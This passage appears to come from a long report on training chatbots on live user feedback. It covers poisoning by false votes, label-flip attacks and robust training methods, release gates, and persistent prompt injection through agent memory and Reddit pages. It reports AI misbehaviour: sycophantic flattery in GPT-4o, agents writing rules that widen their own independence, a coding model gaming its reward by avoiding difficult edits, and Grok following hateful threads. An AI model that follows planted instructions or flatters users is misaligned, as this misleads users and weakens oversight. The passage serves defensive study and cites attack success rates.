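In a fresh test, this check held back 76% of the lies about known facts, but also 27% of true new facts. It was no better than chance at telling lies about the invented people from true facts about them, because the model had no earlier knowledge of these people. It also failed to distinguish a lie about a known fact from a genuine change, such as a new person taking office, because both contradict what the model learned earlier.

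The researchers also had a second language model judge each claim, sometimes with a trusted source to consult. The table shows how often two judges, phi4 (14 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), accepted different kinds of claim.

| Claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| True new fact, with a source | 99% | 65% |
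| True new fact, without a source | 0% | 0% |
| True change to a known fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| True change to a known fact, without a source | 4% | 1% |

Both judges kept out nearly all the lies, but they also rejected every true new fact that came without a source. They rejected most genuine changes even when there was a source and the instructions said it was correct. Such a judge would probably keep wags out of the model, but it would also reject the first user's report of a real problem. The experiment also used isolated claims. To apply this method to votes, a company would have to find the factual claims in each response. Judges that evaluate whole conversations instead can backfire, as the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues showed.

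To recover the genuine changes, the researchers let through any claim that matched a trusted source, regardless of the judge's verdict. With phi4 as the judge and sources for half the claims, the main model learned 47% of the genuine changes, compared with 19% when the judge decided alone. The number of lies per 1,000 learned claims fell from 23 to 9.

Checking claims against sources depends on attackers being unable to plant fake ones. In another test with a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time, the researchers gave 30% of the lies about known facts a matching fake source. The system then learned 65 lies per 1,000 claims, compared with 41 when it used the judge alone. Someone who promotes wags could publish a page about them, so a company would need sources that its users can't easily edit or create. The researchers suggest waiting for several independent confirmations. The company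 would then have to check where each source got its information, because ten copies of one page are no better than one. Until the confirmations arrive, it could keep new claims in a memory that it can erase.

They also considered an adaptive attacker, who has a copy of the original model and submits only lies that the first check would miss. The check missed only 23% of the lies about known facts, but these selected lies passed both the check and the judge, phi4, 11.5% of the time, compared with 2.6% for unselected lies. The check no longer helped, so safety depended entirely on the judge. Keeping the model's weights secret would make this selection harder. The researchers did not test an attacker who also looked for claims that fool the judge.

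### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

If false votes get through the filters, the training method can still limit their effect. Many methods for doing this were designed for random mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO for data in which a known fraction ε of the preferences are the wrong way round. It replaces the usual loss with

*L*_robust = [(1 − ε) *L*(*y*_w, *y*_l) − ε *L*(*y*_l, *y*_w)] / (1 − 2ε),

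where *y*_w is again the preferred answer and *y*_l the rejected one. The second term subtracts the loss the pair would have if its label were reversed. Averaged over correct and reversed labels, the unwanted terms cancel, and what remains is the loss the correct labels would have given. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

The correction works if mistakes are equally likely everywhere. Suppose 100 of 10,000 preferences are false, so ε is 1%. If all 100 are about wags, along with only one honest preference, the error rate on wags is 99%, and a correction designed for 1% would do almost nothing there.

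*SAFER* (2025) compared random and deliberate errors by reversing between 0.5% and 5% of the labels used to train small reward models. Random reversals hardly changed the models' scores, but reversing labels chosen by analyzing the inside of a reward model greatly reduced the safety score while largely preserving the score on general chat. An ordinary user couldn't carry out this analysis, but a method's success with random errors is still weak evidence that it would withstand a well-informed attacker.

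Newer methods estimate the reliability of each label separately. *RE-PO* (2025) gives doubtful labels less weight. In one example, the task was to answer with a single number, but the response labeled as preferred continued with a long list of unrelated problems. The method estimated that the label had about a 4% chance of being correct. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each preference is correct, reversed or a tie. It then reinforces the correct ones, flips the reversed ones so that their information isn't wasted, and cancels the effect of ties.

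*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts only the preferences that conflict with the model's own ranking of the two answers. In tests with 10% to 30% of labels reversed, the trained model did better than one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. But any method is limited in what it can recover when each pair has only one label and the two answers are close in quality.

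That limit matters for feedback poisoning because the prompts in Hillel's attack make the model about equally likely to write the true and the false statement. The model's own probabilities would therefore offer little evidence that a vote is false. Methods that rely on the model's judgement work worst when it doesn't clearly favour one answer, as the prior check did with invented people.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who deliberately reverses up to *K* labels. Their method makes no attempt to find the false ones. In the simplified models they analyze, reversing one label changes that pair's contribution to the gradient by

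β*v*, with *v* = ψ(*x*, *y*_w) − ψ(*x*, *y*_l),

where ψ turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers. The size of *v* is the same whichever answer the label favors. A company can therefore calculate in advance how much damage a false label on each pair could do, and remove the *K* pairs with the greatest potential for damage.

An attacker can still reverse labels among the remaining pairs, but their effect is limited. With *N* pairs in total, they can change the average gradient by at most

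*K*δ / (*N* − *K*),

where δ is the largest possible impact among the pairs that remain. With 10,000 pairs, *K* = 100 and δ = 0.5, this is about 0.005. The company also pays a price for discarding 100 pairs, most or all of which may be honest. A softer version reduces their weight without removing them.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues reversed the 48,000 of 160,000 preferences with the greatest potential impact. They measured how far each trained model's behavior was from that of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. The distance was 0.155 with ordinary DPO, and removing the high-impact pairs reduced it to 0.018. This defense helped much less when the attacker instead chose labels that would push the model toward a particular target, lowering the distance from 0.130 to 0.118. In that comparison, training with and without the defense included an additional penalty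 that kept the model close to its starting point.

Reversing 30% of the labels was a severe stress test. With fewer false labels, the method could do more harm than the attack, because the company would still be discarding useful data. The company also has to guess *K*. If *K* is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, more honest feedback is lost. The analysis covers only attackers who reverse labels on existing pairs, but chatbot users can also write new prompts.

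*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) offers a guarantee for a different training method, which updates the model in rounds based on users' preferences. To have a significant chance of altering the final model, an attacker must control a number of preferences in each round that grows with the square root of the dataset's size. With a dataset 100 times larger, the attacker needs about ten times as many false preferences, which is encouraging for large services, although the required share of the data falls to a tenth of what it was. The result also suggests that neither the number nor the share of poisoned preferences works as a universal rule, because the amount an attacker needs depends on how the company trains its model.

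### Release gates and rollback

A release gate can work without information about who cast the votes, but only if its tests detect harmful changes. Tests can miss such changes; Hillel and colleagues found that the model's score on a general exam was about 2% higher after the attack with false financial news.

A bigger exam wouldn't help much. If one in a million possible questions is about wags, an exam of 10,000 randomly chosen questions has only about a 1% chance of including one. If it does, a wrong answer lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice among the normal differences between checkpoints.

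Metales and Grabenheinrich tested a gate of this kind, which they had designed as their main safety check. After each small batch of claims, they checked whether the model had become worse at unrelated facts and, if so, restored the previous version. The table shows the gate's results when a simulated judge of varying accuracy had already filtered the claims.

| Judge's accuracy | Lies among learned claims, no gate | Lies among learned claims, with gate | New facts learned, no gate | New facts learned, with gate |
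|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22.2% | 22.0% | 60% | 46% |
| 70% | 15.3% | 14.7% | 67% | 40% |
| 80% | 9.8% | 10.2% | 71% | 63% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 80% | 79% |

The gate barely changed the share of lies among the claims the model learned. It reduced the number of lies only by making the model learn less of everything, because each rejected batch also contained true claims. Learning a lie about one fact has little effect on the model's answers about unrelated facts, so the gate couldn't separate harmful batches from harmless ones.

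A better gate would test the subjects that users had voted on. If a company received 200 votes about wags, it could ask the old and new checkpoints what a wag is and have someone examine any change. The researchers suggest building tests around each incoming claim, but did not try it. The company would have to sort its feedback by subject and decide which answers are correct, which would be hard for millions of subjects. It could reasonably start with subjects that receive sudden bursts of votes. Zhang and colleagues also propose looking for unusually large or concentrated changes in the weights, but did not test this either.

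A company that releases a bad checkpoint can restore an earlier one only if it notices the problem and still has a clean version. The flattery in GPT-4o was obvious within days, but a false claim about an obscure animal might go unnoticed for months. At one checkpoint every five hours, a company would produce 144 in 30 days, any of which might contain the false claim. Going back a month would also undo everything the model had learned from honest users since then. The company could instead retrain from the last clean checkpoint without the false votes, but only if it had kept the interaction log and could identify those votes.

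## Does leaving the weights alone remove the problem?

A company can let its chatbot learn from users without changing the weights by storing lessons from past conversations as text for it to read later. User votes then can't change the model itself, but the stored text still affects the chatbot's answers, as do the posts and web pages it reads while answering. Manipulating this text is often faster and takes less effort than poisoning the weights, although the damage is usually easier to repair.

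### What a system with frozen weights can learn

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this kind of learning in a simulated bank. An agent talked to customers played by another language model and had to leave the bank's database in the correct state. It could search about 700 policy documents, but even leading models complete only about a quarter of the tasks on a single attempt. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. After each conversation, it received feedback and wrote a lesson of the form "when this happens, do that" into a memory called Spark, which it could search in later conversations.

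The researchers compared two levels of feedback. The weaker was a single verdict of success or failure, like a customer's confirmation that a problem is solved. The stronger added a correction after each failure, listing the actions the agent should have taken. The table shows the share of conversations in which the agent completed the task.

| Model | No memory | Verdicts only | Verdicts and corrections |
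|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The gains appeared only once the memory contained notes. With corrections, Mistral Large completed 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. It did better with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5 than with its own, completing 28.9% of its tasks.

These are large improvements for a method that needs no training, but the agent repeated the same tasks, so the results don't show how well it would handle new kinds of problem. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes Spark. The feedback was also always correct, because a program compared the database with the right answer. By contrast, customers in Kongsilp's customer-service experiment sincerely thanked the model for work it had not done. An agent that treated such thanks as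 proof of success would store a failed approach as one that works.

Tablan and colleagues point out that every change to a model's weights requires a new round of safety evaluation, and that storing lessons in a memory avoids this. That saves money, but a new lesson can then affect the next customer without passing a release check. Spark automatically filters out entries it classifies as malicious or low in quality, but no person reviewed the entries in the experiment.

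### Private and shared memory

A false claim about wags in one user's private memory misleads nobody else. Spark, however, shares each lesson with every agent connected to the same memory, including agents that serve other users. A rule about wags from one conversation could then appear in answers to all of those agents' users.

In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that someone with only ordinary user access could make an agent store misleading rules in such a memory. With GPT-4o, accuracy on other people's math problems fell from 91% to 40%. This attack needed no training, while Hillel's attackers needed at least 100 votes and a round of training to have a clear effect on a model.

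A company can limit the damage by sharing memory only within a group, such as the staff of one firm. Spark can be divided this way. The agents then learn from fewer people, but a hostile customer of one firm can't affect the customers of another.

Private memory has a different weakness. If an agent reads its user's email, a stranger can send a message containing a false instruction, and the agent may save it as one of the user's preferences. This is prompt injection with a lasting effect. The attack reaches one user at a time, but the attacker doesn't need access to that user's account.

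### How long a planted instruction lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a single planted text affects an agent's later work. The researchers built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and tested five memory systems. In the main experiment, the agent saw the text once, during its first task, and then did ordinary tasks of the same kind. The researchers also tried a version of the text that another language model had repeatedly revised to suit each memory system. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

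| Memory system | Runs with text stored | Later tasks with text retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, so the differences between them arose mostly later. Graphiti, for example, often kept the whole text but returned only short facts when the agent searched its memory, and these could leave out the instruction. Even when agents retrieved the original text, they acted on it only about a quarter of the time in four of the systems, and less often in Mem0.

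The planted text had less effect when the memory already held many other entries. In another experiment, the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into the memory and mixed tasks from all four areas. The text then affected at most about 5% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta, probably because the systems retrieved harmless entries instead. But some task sequences were long, and with Memora the text still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

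Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because an agent that follows a planted instruction can store a record of what it did. When A-MEM retrieved the revised text, the results included such later copies 63% of the time. Several entries that agree may also look like an established rule.

### Memory that goes wrong without an attacker

Private memory can also drift from what its owner wants. Suppose a user in a hurry tells an agent to send an email without showing it to them first. The agent might record that this user never wants to check emails, turning permission for one message into a permanent rule.

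In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for changes like this in OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its long-term memory in text files it edits itself. They generated 70 everyday conversations of 24 turns each, then made four more versions of each by adding a hidden instruction. They ran the resulting 350 test cases with four models.

They rated the changes to the memory files with a Harm Score. Each changed file gets three ratings from 0 to 3, for weaker requirements to ask permission (*a*), wider use of tools (*t*) and more unchecked independence (*u*). The score is

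sum over changed files of *W* × (*a* + *t* + *u*)/3,

where *W* runs from 1 for temporary notes to 3 for the main memory and instruction files. If the note about emails went into the main memory file and had ratings of 3, 0 and 3, it would add 3 × 6/3 = 6 to the score.

The everyday conversations scored between 3.9 and 6.7 on average, depending on the model. The versions with hidden instructions averaged between 4.4 and 6.4, so the instructions added little or nothing overall. Most of the risky notes probably came from the ordinary turns, which were in both kinds of conversation.

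The score is based on what the agent wrote down, not on what it did afterwards. It may also exaggerate the danger, since many changes that human judges considered minor received high scores. Conversations based on real chats from WildChat and LMSYS scored lower than the invented ones, though the agents still made some risky changes.

As a defense, the researchers had three other language models review each change after the conversation and undo it if at least two flagged it as risky. This lowered the average Harm Score to 0.14 or less for every model. It also undid between 49% and 61% of the harmless changes, so the agent would lose much of what its user wanted it to remember.

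The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes. That makes sense for private memory, because users know whether they want to check their emails. It would not protect a shared memory, because the person who planted a false rule would confirm it.

### Does it help to know where an entry came from?

A memory system can also treat entries differently according to their origin, or *provenance*. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, tested this with small models that could run on devices such as robots. Their system, CURATOR, gives each memory entry *m* the score

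ρ(*m*) = [*V*(*m*) − λ*H*(*m*)] / *b*(*m*),

where *V* is its estimated usefulness, *H* its estimated harm and *b* its size in bytes. The constant λ sets how much harm counts. An entry's estimated harm rises if it came from outside the agent, reads like an instruction or has little support from later experience. The system keeps the entries with the highest scores and rejects doubtful ones from other agents.

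Suppose an honest entry and a planted one are the same size and both have a usefulness of 0.8. If λ is 1 and the estimated harm is 0.1 for the honest entry and 0.9 for the planted one, the formula's numerator is 0.7 for the honest entry and −0.1 for the planted one. Usefulness alone could not separate them, because an attacker writes the planted entry to look useful.

The experiments support this reasoning. With four planted entries in memory, the attack succeeded on 75% of the test questions when the researchers left provenance out of the score, and on none when they included it. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was 60% either way. When agents on separate devices shared their memories, checking provenance reduced the attack's success rate from 64% to 3%.

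The protection weakened when attackers could make an entry look like the agent's own experience. With 15 such entries, the attack succeeded 30% of the time. This is still better than no defense, but the system depends on attackers being unable to forge the labels that show where each entry came from.

For live feedback, even an accurate source label may not be enough, because honest and false corrections both come from users. In the attack that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent wrote the harmful rule itself after talking to the attacker, so a simple label would mark the rule as the agent's own experience. The system would also have to record whose conversation led to the rule. Staff could then find everything one account had contributed, and require support from several independent users before a rule applied to everyone.

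### What people post can change the next answer

Attackers don't need access to a chatbot's memory if it reads pages they can edit. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, replies publicly to posts on X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode looked like a repeat of Tay, with the chatbot apparently learning hatred from users.

xAI gave a different explanation. Its statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed an update to software outside the language model. For 16 hours, old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The code contained instructions to follow the tone and context of the user's post and to answer like a human. According to the longer version of the statement that Willison reproduced, these instructions led Grok to go along with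 earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, when it should have refused. xAI removed the code.

According to this explanation, users' posts affected Grok because they were in its context, and no training took place during those 16 hours. It is plausible, but it comes from the company responsible. It also leaves open how much the model's earlier training contributed, since another model might have refused to continue a hateful thread given the same instructions.

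The incident then affected Grok again. When people asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. A week after the original outburst, Willison quoted a post in which xAI said it had changed the prompts to prevent this.

BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed in 2026 that manipulating chatbots' answers can take only about 20 minutes. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes how he published a page on his own website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then presented him as a champion.

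Germain had chosen a subject that hardly anyone searches for. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* calls such gaps in reliable information "data voids". Wags are another example. According to BGR, Google told the BBC that its AI search results were 99% free of spam. Even if that is true on average, it is little guide to subjects where one false page may be the only source.

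### Altered Reddit comments

Popular subjects can be vulnerable too, if chatbots keep returning to the same few pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied agents that run many web searches and write a cited report. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics. Pages that users can write or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved. Some of these pages appeared repeatedly for different questions on the same topic.

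The researchers, who work at Cornell Tech, then added about 13 words of promotion to one such page. In one example, they recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the agent repeated the recommendation in its report, with a link to Reddit as the source. The researchers changed only the copy of the page sent to the agent. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that they considered it unethical to post false information on the live site.

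Agents received the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs, and when they did, they mentioned the promoted product or business in 38% to 51% of their reports. The paper's abstract could be read as saying that 38% to 51% of *all* reports were affected. But if *E* means that the agent receives the text and *M* that it mentions the product, the overall rate is

Pr(*M*) = Pr(*E*) × Pr(*M* | *E*),

which gives between about 22% (0.57 × 0.38) and 39% (0.76 × 0.51). That is still a lot for 13 words. Altering several pages raised the rate among agents that received the text to between 42% and 62%.

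The success rate could be lower on the real Reddit, where moderators might delete the comment or a search engine might show a different part of the page. The researchers also couldn't run the attack on commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research without changing the live web, but they found that 12.1% of Gemini's citations in answering their questions led to user-written pages.

None of the defenses tested worked well without making the reports worse. Ignoring all user-written pages stopped the attack but also removed useful information. Filters for unnatural text backfired because the planted sentences were more fluent than genuine comments, according to Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*.

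Companies already appear to be trying this. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of a Reddit community for biohackers, people who experiment with their own bodies, say that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments have been secretly flooding it with promotional posts to influence chatbots. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) lists this as a coordinated campaign, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence. To find out how much the posts changed chatbots' answers, someone would still have to compare answers with and without them.

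### Why this is not training

People often say, mistakenly, that users "trained" Grok, or that Germain trained ChatGPT to admire his eating. xAI encouraged this mistake in its first statement about the July posts, which CBS News quoted, by saying that X's users helped it identify where "training could be improved". Musk's explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", was closer to what xAI later described.

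A retrieved page stops affecting a chatbot's answers once the chatbot can no longer find it, whereas the effects of training can remain. To tell the two apart, someone could ask the same version of the model the same question several times, each in a new conversation with search and memory switched off. If the hot-dog title no longer appears, it probably came from the page. If it still appears, it may have come from training or be a guess.

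Whether the problem is in the weights affects how a company can fix it. xAI could stop Grok from following hateful threads by removing some code. Retraining the model would have taken longer, and Grok would still have been instructed to follow the tone of those threads.

### Which route is worse?

The table compares the three ways in which one group of users can affect what a chatbot tells other people.

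| | Weights | Shared memory | Retrieved posts and pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast an attack works | After the next training round, from hours to months | From the next conversation that retrieves the entry | Once the search tool finds the text |
| Whom it reaches | Everyone who uses that version | Everyone whose agent reads that memory | Anyone whose question leads to the page, even on competing chatbots |
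| How easily staff can find it | Hard, because they must ask the right question | Easier, because they can read and search the entries | Often easiest, because the answer may cite the page |
| How easily they can undo it | They must restore an old version or retrain | They can delete the entry and any copies | They can block the page, but the attacker can publish another |

Someone who attacks a chatbot through retrieval can check immediately whether the attack worked, and companies can respond just as quickly. According to Lawfare, one company can sharply reduce Reddit's role in the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive, without announcing it. Doing so could stop a spam campaign overnight, but it would also remove honest users' advice, and few people would know that anything had changed.

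The harm an attack does depends partly on how long it lasts. If 1,000 people a day ask about a product and the chatbot repeats a false claim from a page 30% of the time, it will give 600 wrong answers before the company blocks the page two days later. The same claim in the weights would cause 27,000 wrong answers if nobody noticed it for 90 days. On an obscure subject, though, a false page or memory entry might also last for months before anyone complained.

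Text from the other routes can also end up in the weights later. A company may collect the false page when it gathers text to train its next model. Or a user may read the false claim in an answer, believe it and press thumbs-up, which adds the claim to the interaction log with a sincere positive rating. Freezing the current model prevents neither, so the company would also need to check the data it uses to train the next one.

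## Should live feedback be used for training, and how fast?

Freezing a model's weights protects them from false votes but also prevents the model from learning from users' honest corrections. Whether a company should accept that loss depends on how well it can check what users teach the model and how soon it would notice a mistake. Checking feedback and noticing mistakes are both much easier with code than with personal advice or politics.

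### The case for training on users

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the fullest argument for continued learning in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. They criticize what they call *train-then-fix*, in which developers train a system, release it, and resume training only when it performs badly enough to need it.

Most systems work in a world too complex for any model to handle perfectly, and many still receive a signal that shows how well they are doing, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. Behdin and colleagues call this situation *measurable deployment*. They argue that if a system can't reach a policy that is best in every situation, it will do worse by settling on one policy than by continuing to adjust. A checkers program that has solved the game doesn't need to keep learning, because it can't improve its results.

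This follows only if the signal pushes the system in the right direction. The paper limits its claim to cases where the signal "exists and can be trusted", but it treats click rates and accepted suggestions as reliable and doesn't discuss hostile users. For chatbots, the case for live feedback depends on four claims.

Paid raters may want different things from users. *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on carefully selected preferences pushes answers toward an average and may underrepresent minorities. A rater who reads a conversation about someone else's broken database also can't tell whether the advice fixed it. But users who vote aren't representative either. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, and a company can recruit raters who resemble its users but can't choose who votes. The argument that live feedback represents users better than paid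 raters do is stronger for implicit feedback, because Cursor can record a reaction whenever it shows a suggestion.

A bad version of the model harms nobody in simulation, but Jackson and colleagues argue that simulating users always introduces errors, which training on real sessions avoids. Kongsilp's judge failed when simulated customers became more polite, which shows how much such errors can matter. A company could reduce them by comparing its simulated users with old logs, but those logs contain reactions to old models, so they can't show how people will respond to new behavior.

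The world also changes after a system is released. Behdin and colleagues list four causes: the system's own actions change its users' preferences, outside conditions shift, the company's goals or the law change, and users bring problems that never came up in training. In their demonstration, a controller with a fixed policy fails to balance a pendulum as the joint rusts, but one that keeps learning still balances it.

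A chatbot's weights don't degrade over time, though, so its answers about long-established facts stay as good as they were. It can also look up recent events with a search tool. Behdin and colleagues accept that using new text in the context can count as a form of learning, but they consider it an open question whether a limited context is enough. For example, a coding assistant can use search to find out that a library has changed, but search may not help it learn when programmers want to be interrupted.

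The last claim is that a system that doesn't learn from its feedback stays worse than it could be. The best evidence comes from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that learned from the results of its own decisions about which driver to send to which passenger. Behdin and colleagues report that drivers completed millions of additional rides a year and that annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Before using the system worldwide, Lyft tested it by alternating between ways of matching drivers and riders. Completed rides are also much harder to fake than a thumbs-up, because each one requires a car, a passenger and a payment.

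Their other success story, Cursor Tab, is weaker evidence for continuous learning. Cursor compared its new model with the previous one, but not with a model trained on the same feedback in occasional batches. The result suggests the feedback was useful, but not that Cursor had to use it within hours.

Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to learn, but object that people usually decide when to retrain, which limits the system to what people already know. They prefer a system that decides for itself when and how to update. However, human control of this decision is an important safeguard against coordinated users. Even Cursor's frequent updates depend on human control, because engineers had to change the reward when Composer learned to avoid difficult edits.

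### The case against

The main objection to training on live feedback is that users reward what pleases them, as Meta's experiment with hearts and OpenAI's GPT-4o update both suggest. A company can limit the damage by giving votes a small weight relative to other rewards and by treating complaints differently from praise. OpenAI still considers its vote data useful, partly because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

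Other rewards can correct users' votes only where they measure something users miss. A company that can already test whether an answer is true has little need for users' opinions on that point. Votes are most useful where the company can't run such a test, but they are also most dangerous there because it has no way to notice when users are wrong.

Another objection is that anyone can become a user. A company knows whom it pays to rate answers, and it can test those raters with questions whose answers it knows and dismiss the ones who do badly. An attacker needs only an account to vote. Supporters can reply that there is no publicly confirmed case of a successful attack, and that publishing a web page is an easier way to influence a chatbot. But the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, and the existence of an easier method doesn't make voting any safer.

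The third objection is that a change made for one group reaches everyone. This helps when the change fixes an error, and supporters point out that one programmer's correction can spare thousands of others the same bug. It doesn't help when the change reflects a group's tastes, and Li and colleagues classified only 19% of the comments they studied as corrections that every good answer should satisfy. A model can learn to apply a preference only where it fits, as Li and colleagues' model did. But Williams and colleagues found that a model that can tell users apart may also learn to give harmful encouragement to the 2% of users who reward it.

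### How fast should the updates be?

OpenAI took about three days from the start of the GPT-4o rollout to recognize that the update had gone wrong. A company with Composer's five-hour cycle could release

72 hours / 5 hours ≈ 14

checkpoints in that time. If we count only the two days after OpenAI completed the rollout, the number is still nine. Each of these checkpoints would learn from people's reactions to a model that was already faulty.

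Fast training on live feedback helps correct a fault when users dislike it and their reactions show that. More training on the same votes would probably not have fixed GPT-4o's flattery, and might have made it worse, because users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the new version.

The GPT-4o case only partly supports slower updates. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts before the release, so more time for review would not have helped unless OpenAI was prepared to block the release over those doubts. The problem became clear only after the public began using the model, and OpenAI concluded that public use helps it find changes in tone that its tests miss.

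How much does a company gain by updating every few hours? Behdin and colleagues describe the performance of a periodically retrained system as a sawtooth: it falls gradually, then jumps back up after each retraining. Suppose a model loses *e* percentage points of accuracy per day and the company restores them every *T* days. The average loss is

*eT* / 2.

If *e* is 0.1, retraining every 60 days gives an average loss of 3 points. Weekly retraining reduces this to 0.35 points, and a five-hour cycle to about 0.01. In this example, switching from 60 days to weekly retraining achieves almost 90% of the possible gain. Retraining every five hours instead of weekly gains only about another third of a point, which a company could easily lose if its review got worse. Real changes are less regular, though, and a coding assistant that keeps suggesting a command that stopped working yesterday may need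 an update today.

Frequent small updates also make mistakes easier to trace. OpenAI combined several changes in the GPT-4o update and could say only that each may have contributed. With 14 small updates, staff can test the seventh checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the start of the problem, and so on, finding the responsible update in about four tests. If it is the third, going back to the second checkpoint discards 12 checkpoints, or 60 hours of learning, which is a small loss compared with months of work.

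This works only if the company keeps its old checkpoints and the problem appears suddenly. Behdin and colleagues advise companies to treat checkpoints as evolving rather than as separate versions, but to keep a fallback they can switch to. To trace faults, a company needs more than one fallback, and it also has to watch for gradual drift. Suppose a release gate allows a checkpoint to score up to one point lower than its predecessor, and each checkpoint loses half a point. All 14 pass, but together they lose seven points. To prevent this, the gate should also compare each checkpoint with a fixed older version.

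A short cycle also favors feedback that arrives quickly. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but someone who asks whether to leave a job may not know for a year whether the advice was good. If the model is updated every five hours, it can learn only from the user's first reaction to the advice.

We can estimate when a delay for review is worthwhile. Let *q* be the probability that an update contains a serious fault, *c* the share of such faults that the review catches, and *D* the number of hours a fault would otherwise last. Let *h* be the harm the fault does per hour, *g* the benefit the update brings per hour, and *r* the length of the review in hours. If we ignore the cost of the reviewers' time, the review is worth the delay when

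*q c D h* > *r g*.

As an invented example, suppose 2% of updates have a serious fault, a two-day review catches half of them, and a fault lasts four days, about as long as in the GPT-4o case including the rollback. The left side is then 0.96*h* and the right side is 48*g*, so review is worth the delay only if the fault does at least 50 times as much harm per hour as the update does good. If the fault would go unnoticed for 90 days, the threshold falls to 2.2 times. A fault that nobody notices often does less harm per hour and is harder for reviewers to catch, but the decision still depends heavily on how long a fault would last.

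Fast updates are better if users or automatic tests reveal most faults within hours, each update changes little, and restoring an earlier version undoes most of the harm. Slow updates are better if faults tend to stay hidden and could do users lasting harm before they are found, and if reviewers can recognize them before release and have the authority to stop it. Code suggestions plausibly meet the first set of conditions. Medical and personal advice fit the second better, although the GPT-4o case shows that a company can't assume its review will be effective.

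### Five ways to use feedback

A company doesn't have to choose between training on every vote and ignoring them all. The table compares five designs.

| Design | How quickly it responds | Exposure to coordinated users | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous updates | Hours | High, because votes change the shared weights and attackers can check the result the same day | Constant training, testing and monitoring |
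| Reviewed batches | Weeks or months | Lower, if staff check the subjects that received votes | Staff time for every batch |
| Feedback only to find faults | Days for urgent repairs, otherwise the next release | Low, because false reports waste time but don't determine the correction | Staff to investigate and write corrections |
| Feedback only to choose between finished models | Once per release | Low for a particular false claim, higher for general tone | Several candidate models and a live test |
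| Adaptation confined to one user | Soon for that user, never for others | Very low | Storage or computing power for each user |

**Continuous updates** suit problems that change quickly and have a signal that is hard to fake. Behdin and colleagues recommend deliberately disturbing the rewards while developing such a system to see how it reacts. A company could test its resistance to feedback poisoning the same way. Its staff could vote for a harmless invented claim, such as the one about wags, in a copy of the training process and count how many votes it takes to change the model.

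**Reviewed batches** give staff time to apply filters and ask the new model about subjects with unusual votes. People would also have to read at least some of the examples, because the filters in Ju's experiments failed against users who all gave the same misleading label. A company with few reviewers may therefore get little protection from delaying training.

**Using feedback only to find faults** stops votes from directly changing the model's weights. If many users vote down an answer about wags, staff investigate and, if the complaint is justified, write a test or a correct example. A coordinated group can draw staff's attention to a subject but can't decide what the model learns. The weakness is that staff can read only a small share of the votes. If they read a random 1,000 of a million votes, and 100 of the million are about wags, they will most likely see none of them. They would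 be just as likely to miss honest complaints about an equally obscure subject.

**Choosing between finished models** gives users very little room to plant a specific claim. A choice among four candidates contains at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Users can't get a model that describes wags as real unless one of the candidates already does. They can still favor a flattering candidate, and the effects of such choices accumulate over many releases.

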